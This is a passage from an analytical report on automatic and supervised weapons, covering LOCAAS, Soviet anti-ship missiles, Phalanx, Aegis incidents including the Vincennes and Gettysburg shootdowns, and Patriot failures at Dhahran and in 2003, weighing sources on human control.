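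Published figures for the area LOCAAS could search differ. Work gives 62 square miles after a flight of 70 miles, CSBA gives a goal of 50 square kilometres (19 square miles) with a range of 100 kilometres, and FAS gives 33 square nautical miles (44 square miles). The CSBA and FAS figures are roughly compatible. In a 2005 test reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so it could fly about 80 on 30 minutes of fuel. If FAS's figure assumes that the munition searched the whole way, its seeker covered a strip about 0.4 nautical miles wide. After flying 100 kilometres to the target area, it could search about 14 square miles, not far from CSBA's 19. Work's figure looks too high, because it would require a strip six times as wide. He may have mistaken the range for the area, since he cites CSBA's study and 100 kilometres is 62 miles.

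### The tests and the cancellation

The tests went well but were few. In the third and last flight of an unpowered version, a light aircraft released the munition about a mile from a group of targets, and it picked out a Scud launcher from among tanks. According to Warwick, the manufacturer claimed that it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. The Air Force then paid for a powered version under a $32.9 million contract in December 1998. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) reports four rounds of tests with the seeker carried on an aircraft and three successful free flights in which the munition identified and tracked vehicles. CSBA calls the recognition software "surprisingly successful". None of these sources gives the rate of false attacks in ordinary traffic, which a commander would most want to know.

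Work's explanation of why the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS is incomplete. He writes that its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially with larger areas and longer searches, and that a data link could have solved the problem, but at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. However, the Air Force did not buy the munition even after a data link had worked in at least one demonstration. According to CSBA, the Air Force had insisted on the link, and the engineers built one. In the test of 21 October 2005, the munition searched for targets and reported them to an operator over a satellite link. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) quotes a company vice president who said that the test included a successful redirection of the weapon.

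Work also explains the worry by quoting Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon to finish its engagement in the time its commander intends, and otherwise to stop or ask for instructions. But the directive dates from 2012, and CSBA had reported in March 2007 that the Air Force seemed ready to abandon LOCAAS. Leaders may have had the same concern earlier, but they were not applying that rule.

Watts blames senior officers' "cultural reluctance" to let software decide on attacks. As evidence, he cites the demand for a data link and the Army's decision to drop a similar loitering missile, though he concedes that cost may have influenced the Army. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* partly supports him, reporting that the munition's future might depend on a "man-in-the-loop" capability even while it was the Air Force's top priority for new armaments.

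Cost could also have been a reason for ending the programme. The target price was $33,000 each in 1998 dollars for 12,000 munitions. By late 2005 the manufacturer's estimate was about $75,000, even for an order of 50,000. Watts considered that cheap compared with a cruise missile, but he also notes that many research projects of this kind never reach production. Neither he nor Work quotes the official who made the decision, and their accounts are not independent, since Work was at CSBA before 2009 and cites Watts's study. Fear of wrong attacks clearly changed the design of LOCAAS, but it is less certain that it ended the programme.

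### Soviet missiles that sent back a picture

The Soviet navy had put an operator in the loop four decades earlier. In 1956 the government ordered two missiles to attack ships beyond the horizon, the P-6 for submarines and the P-35 for surface ships. They entered service in the early 1960s. *Soviet/Russian Cruise Missiles* (Kopp, 2009) describes a weapon 10 metres long that weighed 4.5 tonnes, flew at one and a half times the speed of sound and had a range of about 200 nautical miles.

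A reconnaissance aircraft or helicopter located the target with radar. The crew fired on that report, and the missile climbed to its cruising height, where the launching vessel tracked it and steered it by radio. When the missile's radar covered the target area, it relayed the image to an operator, who saw the echoes of the whole formation, chose one and locked the seeker on to it. Efremov, who became the design bureau's chief designer in 1984, writes in *Cruise Missiles – Russia's National Weapon* that the operator checked that the lock was stable before ordering the missile to dive. The missile lost the radio link when it dropped below the horizon, and it flew the last part without the operator's control.

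Like the operator of a Bat, he could not tell a ship's nationality from its echo. But he saw the picture after the missile had flown most of the way, so the age of the original report mattered much less than it did for a TASM. The picture also let him reject a lone ship well away from the formation as a target.

Kopp writes that the link forced a submarine to stay on the surface for up to 30 minutes or more, exposed to attack, until its missiles' seekers switched on. An enemy could also jam the radio. The missile had to fly high enough to stay in sight of the launching vessel, which made it easier for radar to find. At its lowest cruising height, 1,300 feet, its range fell to about 55 nautical miles. The radio horizon is about 44 nautical miles away at that height and about 187 at the greatest height, 23,000 feet. Adding a few miles for the height of the ship's antenna brings both numbers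 close to Kopp's ranges, so the link seems to have limited the missile's reach at least as much as its fuel did.

Soviet designers responded in two ways. The P-70 Ametist, begun in 1959, was a fire-and-forget missile that a submarine could launch without surfacing, but the submarine had to come within 40 nautical miles of the target, where escorts and aircraft were searching for it. The P-500 Bazalt of 1975 kept the operator and had a link that was harder to jam and could guide missiles against eight targets.

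Efremov mentions that even the P-6 had a mode in which it selected a target without the operator. A crew under attack or facing heavy jamming could presumably have used that mode, so whether a person chose the target depended partly on procedure.

### How good is the evidence for Granit?

The P-700 Granit, which entered service in the early 1980s, had a long range, could be launched underwater, and had no operator choosing the target in flight. MilitaryRussia (2017), a site run by the researcher Dmitry Kornev, says the original brief called for a missile that could choose the main target in a formation without contact with its launcher. The software used the size of each ship and its distance from the expected position, and picked the largest.

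Kornev writes that missiles fired in a salvo locate the ships by radar, exchange data and divide the targets among themselves according to the target type the crew entered before launch. They then switch off their radars, descend, and switch them on again near the predicted position of their assigned ships. In Efremov's account, one missile flies high and finds targets for the rest, which stay lower. If the defenders shoot it down, another takes over. In this account, the surviving missiles attack the next ship on the list once the first is destroyed.

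Efremov was in a position to know, but he was also promoting his bureau's products, and his article praises their export prospects. Parts of his description closely resemble Fandom's *P-700 Granit*, a wiki page, and one may have copied the other. In CMANO-DB, a database for a naval computer game, the high-flying missile reports to the launching vessel instead of the other missiles. The database lists Wikipedia among its sources. www1.ru's *The P-700 Granit, aircraft carrier killer, guaranteed a strategic advantage* (2024) repeats the claim about sharing targets without evidence. These retellings add little to the original claim.

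The missiles probably exchanged data and had some method of dividing targets. Kornev names the exchange system and the institute that developed it, his account agrees with Efremov's on this point, and the technology of the time was sufficient. The single high-flying leader is more doubtful, since Kornev's account has no such missile. We don't know how well any of this worked. Efremov calls the official tests a success but gives no results, and neither he nor Kornev shows that a salvo ever sorted real warships from decoys or merchant ships. A rule that favours the largest ship would work against an aircraft carrier but could also pick a tanker.

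### Comparing the limits

The five questions from the start of the report bring out how differently these weapons were restricted.

| | CAPTOR | LOCAAS | P-6 and P-35 | Granit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the human know about the target? | Enemy submarines might pass this place | Launchers were probably in this area | A reported group of ships, then its radar image | A reported group of ships |
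| What could the weapon attack? | Submerged submarines | Vehicles that matched its library | The ship the operator chose | Probably the largest ship, or a share of the formation |
| Over what area? | The reach of one torpedo | About 14 to 62 square miles | The radar's view | The radar's view near the expected position |
| For how long? | As long as the mine stayed active | Up to 30 minutes, including the flight out | About a quarter of an hour | About a quarter of an hour |
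| Could anyone stop it? | No | Only with the later data link | Yes, until the final dive | Apparently not |

CAPTOR was probably the safest for bystanders, even though it had the longest active life and nobody watched it. It did not move, and few vessels except warships travel under water. LOCAAS had a more elaborate sensor and a far shorter active life, but many vehicles on roads resemble its targets. It is therefore hard to judge a weapon's safety from its limits on time or area without knowing what else is in the area.

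A small search area also requires better intelligence. Suppose a Scud launcher drives off at 30 miles an hour as an aircraft releases a LOCAAS 100 kilometres away. The munition takes about 20 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square miles, with a radius of ten miles. Covering that circle would take about 16 munitions at CSBA's figure of 19 square miles each, which is a full load for an F-16 fighter according to FAS. With the invented traffic and error rate used earlier, those 16 would make about three wrong attacks if they searched the whole circle. If the aircraft were close enough for a munition to arrive within five minutes, one munition would nearly cover the area.

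A data link would let an operator reject the wrong targets, but Savage and colleagues describe one operator controlling several munitions at once. With 16 munitions in the air, the operator might have only seconds to check each picture. FAS lists a load of 120 munitions for the B-1 bomber.

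## Automatic ship defence under human supervision: Phalanx and Aegis

The crew of a warship under missile attack may lose the ship if they hesitate, whereas an operator supervising a LOCAAS could have let a doubtful target go and lost only a munition. Navies therefore bought supervised autonomous weapons, which can fire without waiting for an operator's approval. The two best known, both American, are Phalanx, a gun that defends one ship at close range, and Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that can defend a whole group of ships.

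According to Work, American interest in automatic air defence arose from the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic attack from the air. In 1956 the US Navy began to develop the Naval Tactical Data System, a computer system to control the air defence of a task force. Anti-ship missiles then made ships harder to defend. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Styx missiles, and later missiles flew lower or faster.

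### The time budget

A missile flying just above the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is quite close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the way the air bends radar waves slightly downward. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. At 700 metres a second, it takes 39.

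The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose they want to destroy the attacking missile 10 km from the ship with a defensive missile that averages 900 metres a second. It needs 11 seconds to get there, so they must launch it while the slower attacker is still 13 km away, or the faster one 18 km away.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first possible detection to impact | 92 seconds | 39 seconds |
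| From first possible detection to the last useful launch | 48 seconds | 14 seconds |
| From a gun opening fire at 1.5 km to impact | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

In the 48 or 14 seconds before launch, the radar must pick the missile out from the echoes of waves and follow it long enough to establish a track, and the crew must decide what it is. A taller mast, with the radar at 40 metres instead of 20, would gain the ship only about 25 seconds against the slower missile. A radar aircraft overhead can detect missiles much further away, but a ship cannot always count on having one.

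The gun's usable firing time is also shorter than five seconds. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* gives an effective range of 1,486 metres, a rate of fire of 75 rounds a second and a muzzle velocity of 1,100 metres a second. At that speed the first rounds take about a second to reach the missile. The gun also has to destroy the missile before it gets very close, because the wreckage can still hit the ship. If it must do so by 500 metres, the gun has 3.3 seconds against the slower missile and 1.4 against the faster.

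An operator who took two seconds to approve the shot would let the slower missile come 600 metres closer and would lose the time to fire 150 rounds. Nobody can usefully approve individual targets at this speed, and any rule that guaranteed a person a minimum time to decide on each one would in effect ban the gun. The operator instead decides beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode, and he has to know whether any friendly aircraft or ships are in its way. He can stop the gun once it starts firing, but probably not before it has fired a hundred rounds.

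### How Phalanx works

The US Navy describes Phalanx as an inner layer of defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past other defences. Many such weapons rely on separate systems on the ship to search for targets, evaluate them and aim the gun. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, Phalanx combines these functions in a single mounting, along with firing, checking whether the target is destroyed, and ceasing fire. It therefore needs little deck space or wiring, and can keep working when the rest of the ship's combat system fails.

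A search radar under the gun's white dome scans around the ship and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever it detects. A computer then tests each object's movement. According to standard descriptions, the three main tests are whether the object is approaching, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could still turn enough to hit the ship. If the object passes, a second radar tracks it and the computer predicts where it will be when the shells arrive, as the M-9 director did against the V-1.

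The Phalanx tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, so the computer can measure how far the rounds are missing, which the M-9 could not do. The computer shifts the aim to close the angle between the rounds and the target, and repeats this correction as long as the gun fires. When the radar shows that the target has broken up or is no longer a threat, the gun stops and the search resumes.

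None of the three tests checks an object's identity, and Phalanx has no IFF equipment, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship can pass all of them. In automatic mode the gun fires when an object passes the tests. In manual mode it tracks the object, but an operator has to press a button to fire. A crew can also turn on "hold fire", which stops the gun from firing while it stays in automatic mode. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had its one working Phalanx set this way on the day it shot down an airliner with missiles.

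FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* reports that the gun went through operational trials aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977 and exceeded its requirements for maintenance and reliability. Those requirements did not cover how well it told targets apart. Production began the next year, with orders for 23 American and 14 foreign systems. The gun's first clear success against a hostile anti-ship missile came more than 40 years later, in January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired at it. The missile was about a mile away, or some five seconds from impact at 300 metres a second.

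### How a crew sets up Aegis

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, works at much longer range than Phalanx. Its SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search the sky while tracking many objects. One set of computers, the command and decision system, keeps a numbered track for each object and combines the radar data with IFF replies and reports from other ships. Another set controls the missiles.

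Officers can write rules for these computers before a battle. Each rule, which the navy calls a doctrine statement, sets what the system does with any track that fits a description. A crew might, for instance, specify anything below 100 metres that approaches from the north at more than 250 metres a second and gives no friendly IFF reply. The crew are then judging a class of objects, hours or days before any particular object appears.

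The crew also choose how much the system does with a track that fits the rules. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes four settings on modern ships. In manual mode, people carry out each step of an engagement. In semi-automatic, the computers prepare a firing solution for selected tracks, and a person decides whether to fire. The third automates more of the preparation but still needs a person to act before launch. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone intervenes. Aegis is therefore an autonomous weapon only in this last mode, which crews keep for attacks too large or too fast for them to handle. Work adds that the ship can quickly return to human control, and that this matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

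The safety of the automatic mode depends heavily on how the crew write the rules. The invented rule above would ignore an airliner at 13,000 feet, but it would also ignore a slow attack drone. If the captain lowered the minimum speed to catch drones, the rule would also cover friendly jets slowing to land on a carrier, and only their IFF replies would protect them.

### USS *Stark*: automatic defence not engaged

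When an Iraqi pilot mistakenly fired two Exocets at the frigate USS *Stark* on 17 May 1987, the ship's Phalanx did not fire. By most accounts of the navy's inquiry, the crew had left the gun in standby. They had tracked the jet on radar and begun to challenge it by radio. The pilot reportedly fired the missiles from about 22 and 15 nautical miles away, so they would have taken roughly 140 and 90 seconds to arrive. The crew did not recognise them as missiles until a lookout saw one coming, seconds before the first impact.

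The automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The gun stood at the stern and the missiles came from nearer the bow, so the ship's superstructure probably blocked the gun's view. The captain would have had to turn the ship as well as switch on the gun, and he would have done either only if somebody had decided in time that the Iraqi jet was dangerous. The crew had little reason to think so, because Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack Iranian shipping and had not attacked American warships. Leaving the gun in standby was also a reasonable precaution against shooting down a friendly or neutral aircraft, but it was a mistake to keep it there once an armed jet had turned towards the ship.

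After the attack, the navy revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In September 1987 the United States also warned airlines and air forces that aircraft in the Gulf should listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. The next captain to face an unidentified aircraft from that direction knew that the earlier crew had waited and been attacked.

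### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense released as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second the data Aegis held on the aircraft and what most operators did at their consoles. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, or his chief adviser on air defence, so nobody can be sure what their screens showed.

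The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. Aegis detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing procedure. About three minutes later, a report that it was an F-14 fighter spread through the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight. Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He waited when it reached that distance, then fired two missiles when it was about 10 miles away. This was just over seven minutes after the first detection and about three minutes and 40 seconds after Rogers had learned of a possible threat.

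The tapes and the crew's reports differ on almost everything that would have distinguished a fighter from an airliner.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or believed by some of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Rising throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
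| Type of aircraft | None, because the radar could not show size | F-14 |
| Position | In the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its centre | Off the usual route and turning to attack |

The military IFF reply probably came from a real signal. The identification supervisor had a separate device that showed replies from one small area at a time. He aimed it at the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with the aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the ship's query, and the supervisor would have taken its reply for the airliner's. The command and decision system never attached that reply to the track. Another operator then typed the label "F-14" next to the Airbus's symbol on the large screen, where the captain and his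 staff could read it as fact.

The reports of falling height are harder to explain. The officers' four large screens could not show height. Individual consoles showed it only as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In the last minute before the launch, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on track data, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The air-defence adviser accepted this without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

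General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, thought the coordinator could not have been reading his display. He accepted the view of two navy medical specialists that the coordinator, under stress, had fitted what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator might have mixed up two numbers, or called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have taken it for height. The figure of 7,800 feet, which several men remembered, matches the height recorded on the tape 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling.

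Later analysts have proposed another cause, confusion over track numbers. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, and the system then changed it to 4131. By the last two minutes, 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up its data for five seconds. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received the height and speed of the wrong aircraft, which would explain the report of 445 knots. Fogarty found that the two aircraft had never shared a number at the same time, but someone could still have used the airliner's old number. The idea is unproven because the public text does not show that the other aircraft was descending or that the captain's staff looked at it.

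A coordinator had to order the attack, a supervisor had to press a button to authorise firing, and Rogers had to turn a key, so the engagement was not automatic. The navy removed the part of the report that dealt with the ship's preset rules, so the public cannot know what Aegis would have done in its automatic mode.

### Would better automation have saved the airliner?

Work blames the "cognitive overload" of the commanders, who faced several threats at once, and argues that better automation to combine and process the data might have prevented the attack. Fogarty's findings give him some support. Aegis showed the aircraft's height and IFF reply correctly, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew believed each other instead of that data, which was in a sense the reverse of the automation bias that investigators later found in missile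 crews.

But Aegis made its correct information hard to use. Fogarty asked the navy to consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried a mock-up of the displays and recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also thought that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The operators misread or misreported the data, but the designers had made both mistakes easy, so *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Time's headline for an early account of the findings, draws too sharp a line.

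The two explanations are compatible, since most of the automation Work has in mind would correct these faults. A computer with no authority to fire could have compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing", which would have shown everyone present that the coordinator was mistaken.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether it would have changed the decision. Crowe thought the errors were not critical, because even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". It had taken off from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings, and Rogers had very little time. Crist believed the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

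Crist's view seems stronger. Rogers had held his fire at 20 nautical miles because his electronic sensors detected no fighter radar, so he was still weighing evidence. One of his officers had also called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers had acknowledged this with a raised hand. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, operators read the same height and civil IFF code and took the aircraft for a routine passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. He had an easier decision, since his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, but his judgement shows that the available data could support the right answer.

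Crowe also had an interest in defending the navy. He argued in 1988 that Iran was mainly responsible, and did not acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian territorial waters during the battle.

His reasons for suspicion nonetheless show a danger of automatic firing. A system set to fire on any aircraft that came from a military airfield, closed on the ship and did not answer warnings would have shot down Flight 655 even with accurate data. The airliner's crew were probably too busy during the climb to listen to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. A rule against firing on aircraft climbing in an airway would have saved the airliner, but Iranian fighters sometimes flew along airways too.

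The *Vincennes* also had more time than a sea-skimming missile would have allowed. It had seven minutes because the aircraft was high and the radar could follow it from take-off. Rogers ran short of time because he was busy with the gunboats and wanted to fire before an F-14 could get close enough to attack. Fogarty observed that navy weapons could reach targets too far away for sensors to identify, and could often react before the sensors had identified a target.

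### When Phalanx hit friends

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm missiles at a group of ships that included the battleship USS *Missouri*. A British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot one down. The *Missouri* launched chaff as a decoy. According to the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri* from two or three miles away. That distance is beyond the gun's effective range but within the 5,500 metres that Military Wiki gives as its maximum.

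The rounds almost certainly came from the *Jarrett*, but some people familiar with the incident question the rest of the account. Chaff slows down almost at once and drifts with the wind, so it should be too slow for the gun to treat as a target. They suspect that an operator fired by hand, though nobody has produced evidence of this. The incident is therefore an uncertain example of an automatic weapon choosing the wrong target. Either way, the rounds hit the *Missouri* because it was in their path, and better target selection would not remove that danger.

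A similar incident had occurred in October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast. The Phalanx on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The falling drone was still moving as an incoming threat would, and the gun could not take account of the ship beyond it.

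In the third case, Phalanx attacked a friendly aircraft directly. On 4 June 1996, during a multinational exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* explains that the exercise tested how quickly the crew could respond. They were supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire at it, but the gun shot down the jet. Both airmen ejected, and the *Yugiri* rescued them.

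Sources give very different lengths for the tow cable. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) quotes a Japanese defence official who gave 100 yards, but adds that aircraft may tow a target up to three miles behind them. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives 5.5 to 6 km and a speed of 340 knots. At that speed, a target on the longer cable would pass the ship more than 30 seconds after the aircraft, compared with half a second on the shorter one. The longer distance is much more likely, because no sensible planner would put a live-fire target so close behind two airmen.

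If so, the crew could have kept the airmen safe by waiting half a minute before letting the gun fire. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese official at first suspected a mechanical problem. According to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the Japanese investigation instead blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain. Other accounts specify that the officer gave the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's reach. Phalanx attacked a fast aircraft near the ship, as its designers intended, so the airmen's only protection was the timing of that order.

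### USS *Gettysburg*

Shortly before two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the *Gettysburg* crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Its two airmen watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the navy's investigation, the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

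The jets should have been easy to recognise, since they were American, carried IFF and were flying to their own carrier. But the *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its equipment. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working and believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

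The crew of the *Vincennes* had attached a false military signal to an airliner, whereas the crew of the *Gettysburg* treated the lack of a friendly signal attached to a friendly jet as evidence of an enemy. The second mistake is easier to make when a system normally works, because operators get used to every friend having a label.

The investigators attributed the shots to the captain's decision rather than to an automatic engagement. They judged that decision wrong, given everything he could have known. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him. The War Zone quotes their verdict as "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose quotes it as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The navy removed him from command about a month later.

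Supervision also failed after the first launch. One of the airmen radioed "Stop shooting at us", but, as Air Force Times recounts, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were within about a minute or two of each other. The missile, an SM-2, needs the ship's radar to illuminate the target at the end of its flight, so in principle a crew can still spoil the attack after launch. But the crew would have had to understand the mistake within seconds, and some people in the room did not know what the ship was firing at.

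Official explanations differ in how much weight they give to people and equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's crew, and poor cohesion in the group. The training problem was real, since the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. But the summary does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, which the investigators had described at length.

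Senior officers disclosed more when they briefed reporters. The War Zone reports that the navy had by then started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis. One officer said that the software problem affecting IFF existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews had probably relied on the same faulty identification without knowing it.

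## When supervision fails: the Patriot air defence system

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Like Aegis, it has an automatic mode that makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The case for such weapons rests on the premise that a person who can stop a machine controls it. Two wars against Iraq tested that premise. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, although in each case someone could have prevented it.

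### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station for its operators, and a battalion headquarters usually coordinates six batteries. The computer classifies each radar track mainly by the object's height, speed and direction. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile such as the HARM homes on radar emissions, so it flies straight at the battery.

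The computer also sends an IFF query. The system uses the lack of a reply as one criterion for identifying a hostile missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry. Like a missile, a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed cannot reply.

By the time the operators look at a track, the computer has already classified the object and marked it on the screen with a symbol for its type. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the operators' next decision depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, so no attack happens if a confused crew does nothing. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the same inaction allows an attack. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

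Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. In a nuclear war, Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there would be few harmless objects to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested the borrowed rules were too "brittle" for this, meaning they could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

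The Army began upgrading Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles in 1988, which made the automatic mode hard to avoid. An Iraqi Scud travelled about a mile a second, too fast for operators to work through each step of an interception. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and crews kept using the automatic mode.

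### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later and examined only a small region, called the range gate, around that point. An echo inside the gate confirmed the target. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as a third has no exact form in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every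 tick.

A battery that runs for 100 hours counts 3.6 million ticks, so the error grows to 0.34 seconds. GAO reports how this error affects the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the range gate would have shifted far enough to miss the Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, faster than the 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second) it gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the gate would still have shifted by about 575 metres after 100 hours, four times the shift needed to lose the target.

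A slow clock should do little harm by itself, because the prediction depends on the interval between two radar readings, and both times would be wrong by nearly the same amount. The usual later explanation is that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not others, so the computer compared an accurate time with an inaccurate one. GAO does not discuss this explanation.

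On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, and the system would lose its target, but Army officials did not do the calculation. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February told crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long was too long. The designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before moving, and officials assumed that crews still worked that way. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Turning the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

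The crew's power to stop a launch was useless here because the system never recommended one. Their screen presumably looked much as it did when there were no targets. They could have prevented the failure only if someone had told them to restart the computer every few hours.

### Three encounters in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles, but their rules also allowed them to fire in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query brought no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

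Hawley connects the shooting with the Army's use of automatic mode. But the British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone ordered the launch. If so, the crew had more control than supervision requires, since they approved the attack instead of merely failing to stop it. Their approval would have added no protection, because they had almost nothing to judge by except the computer's classification.

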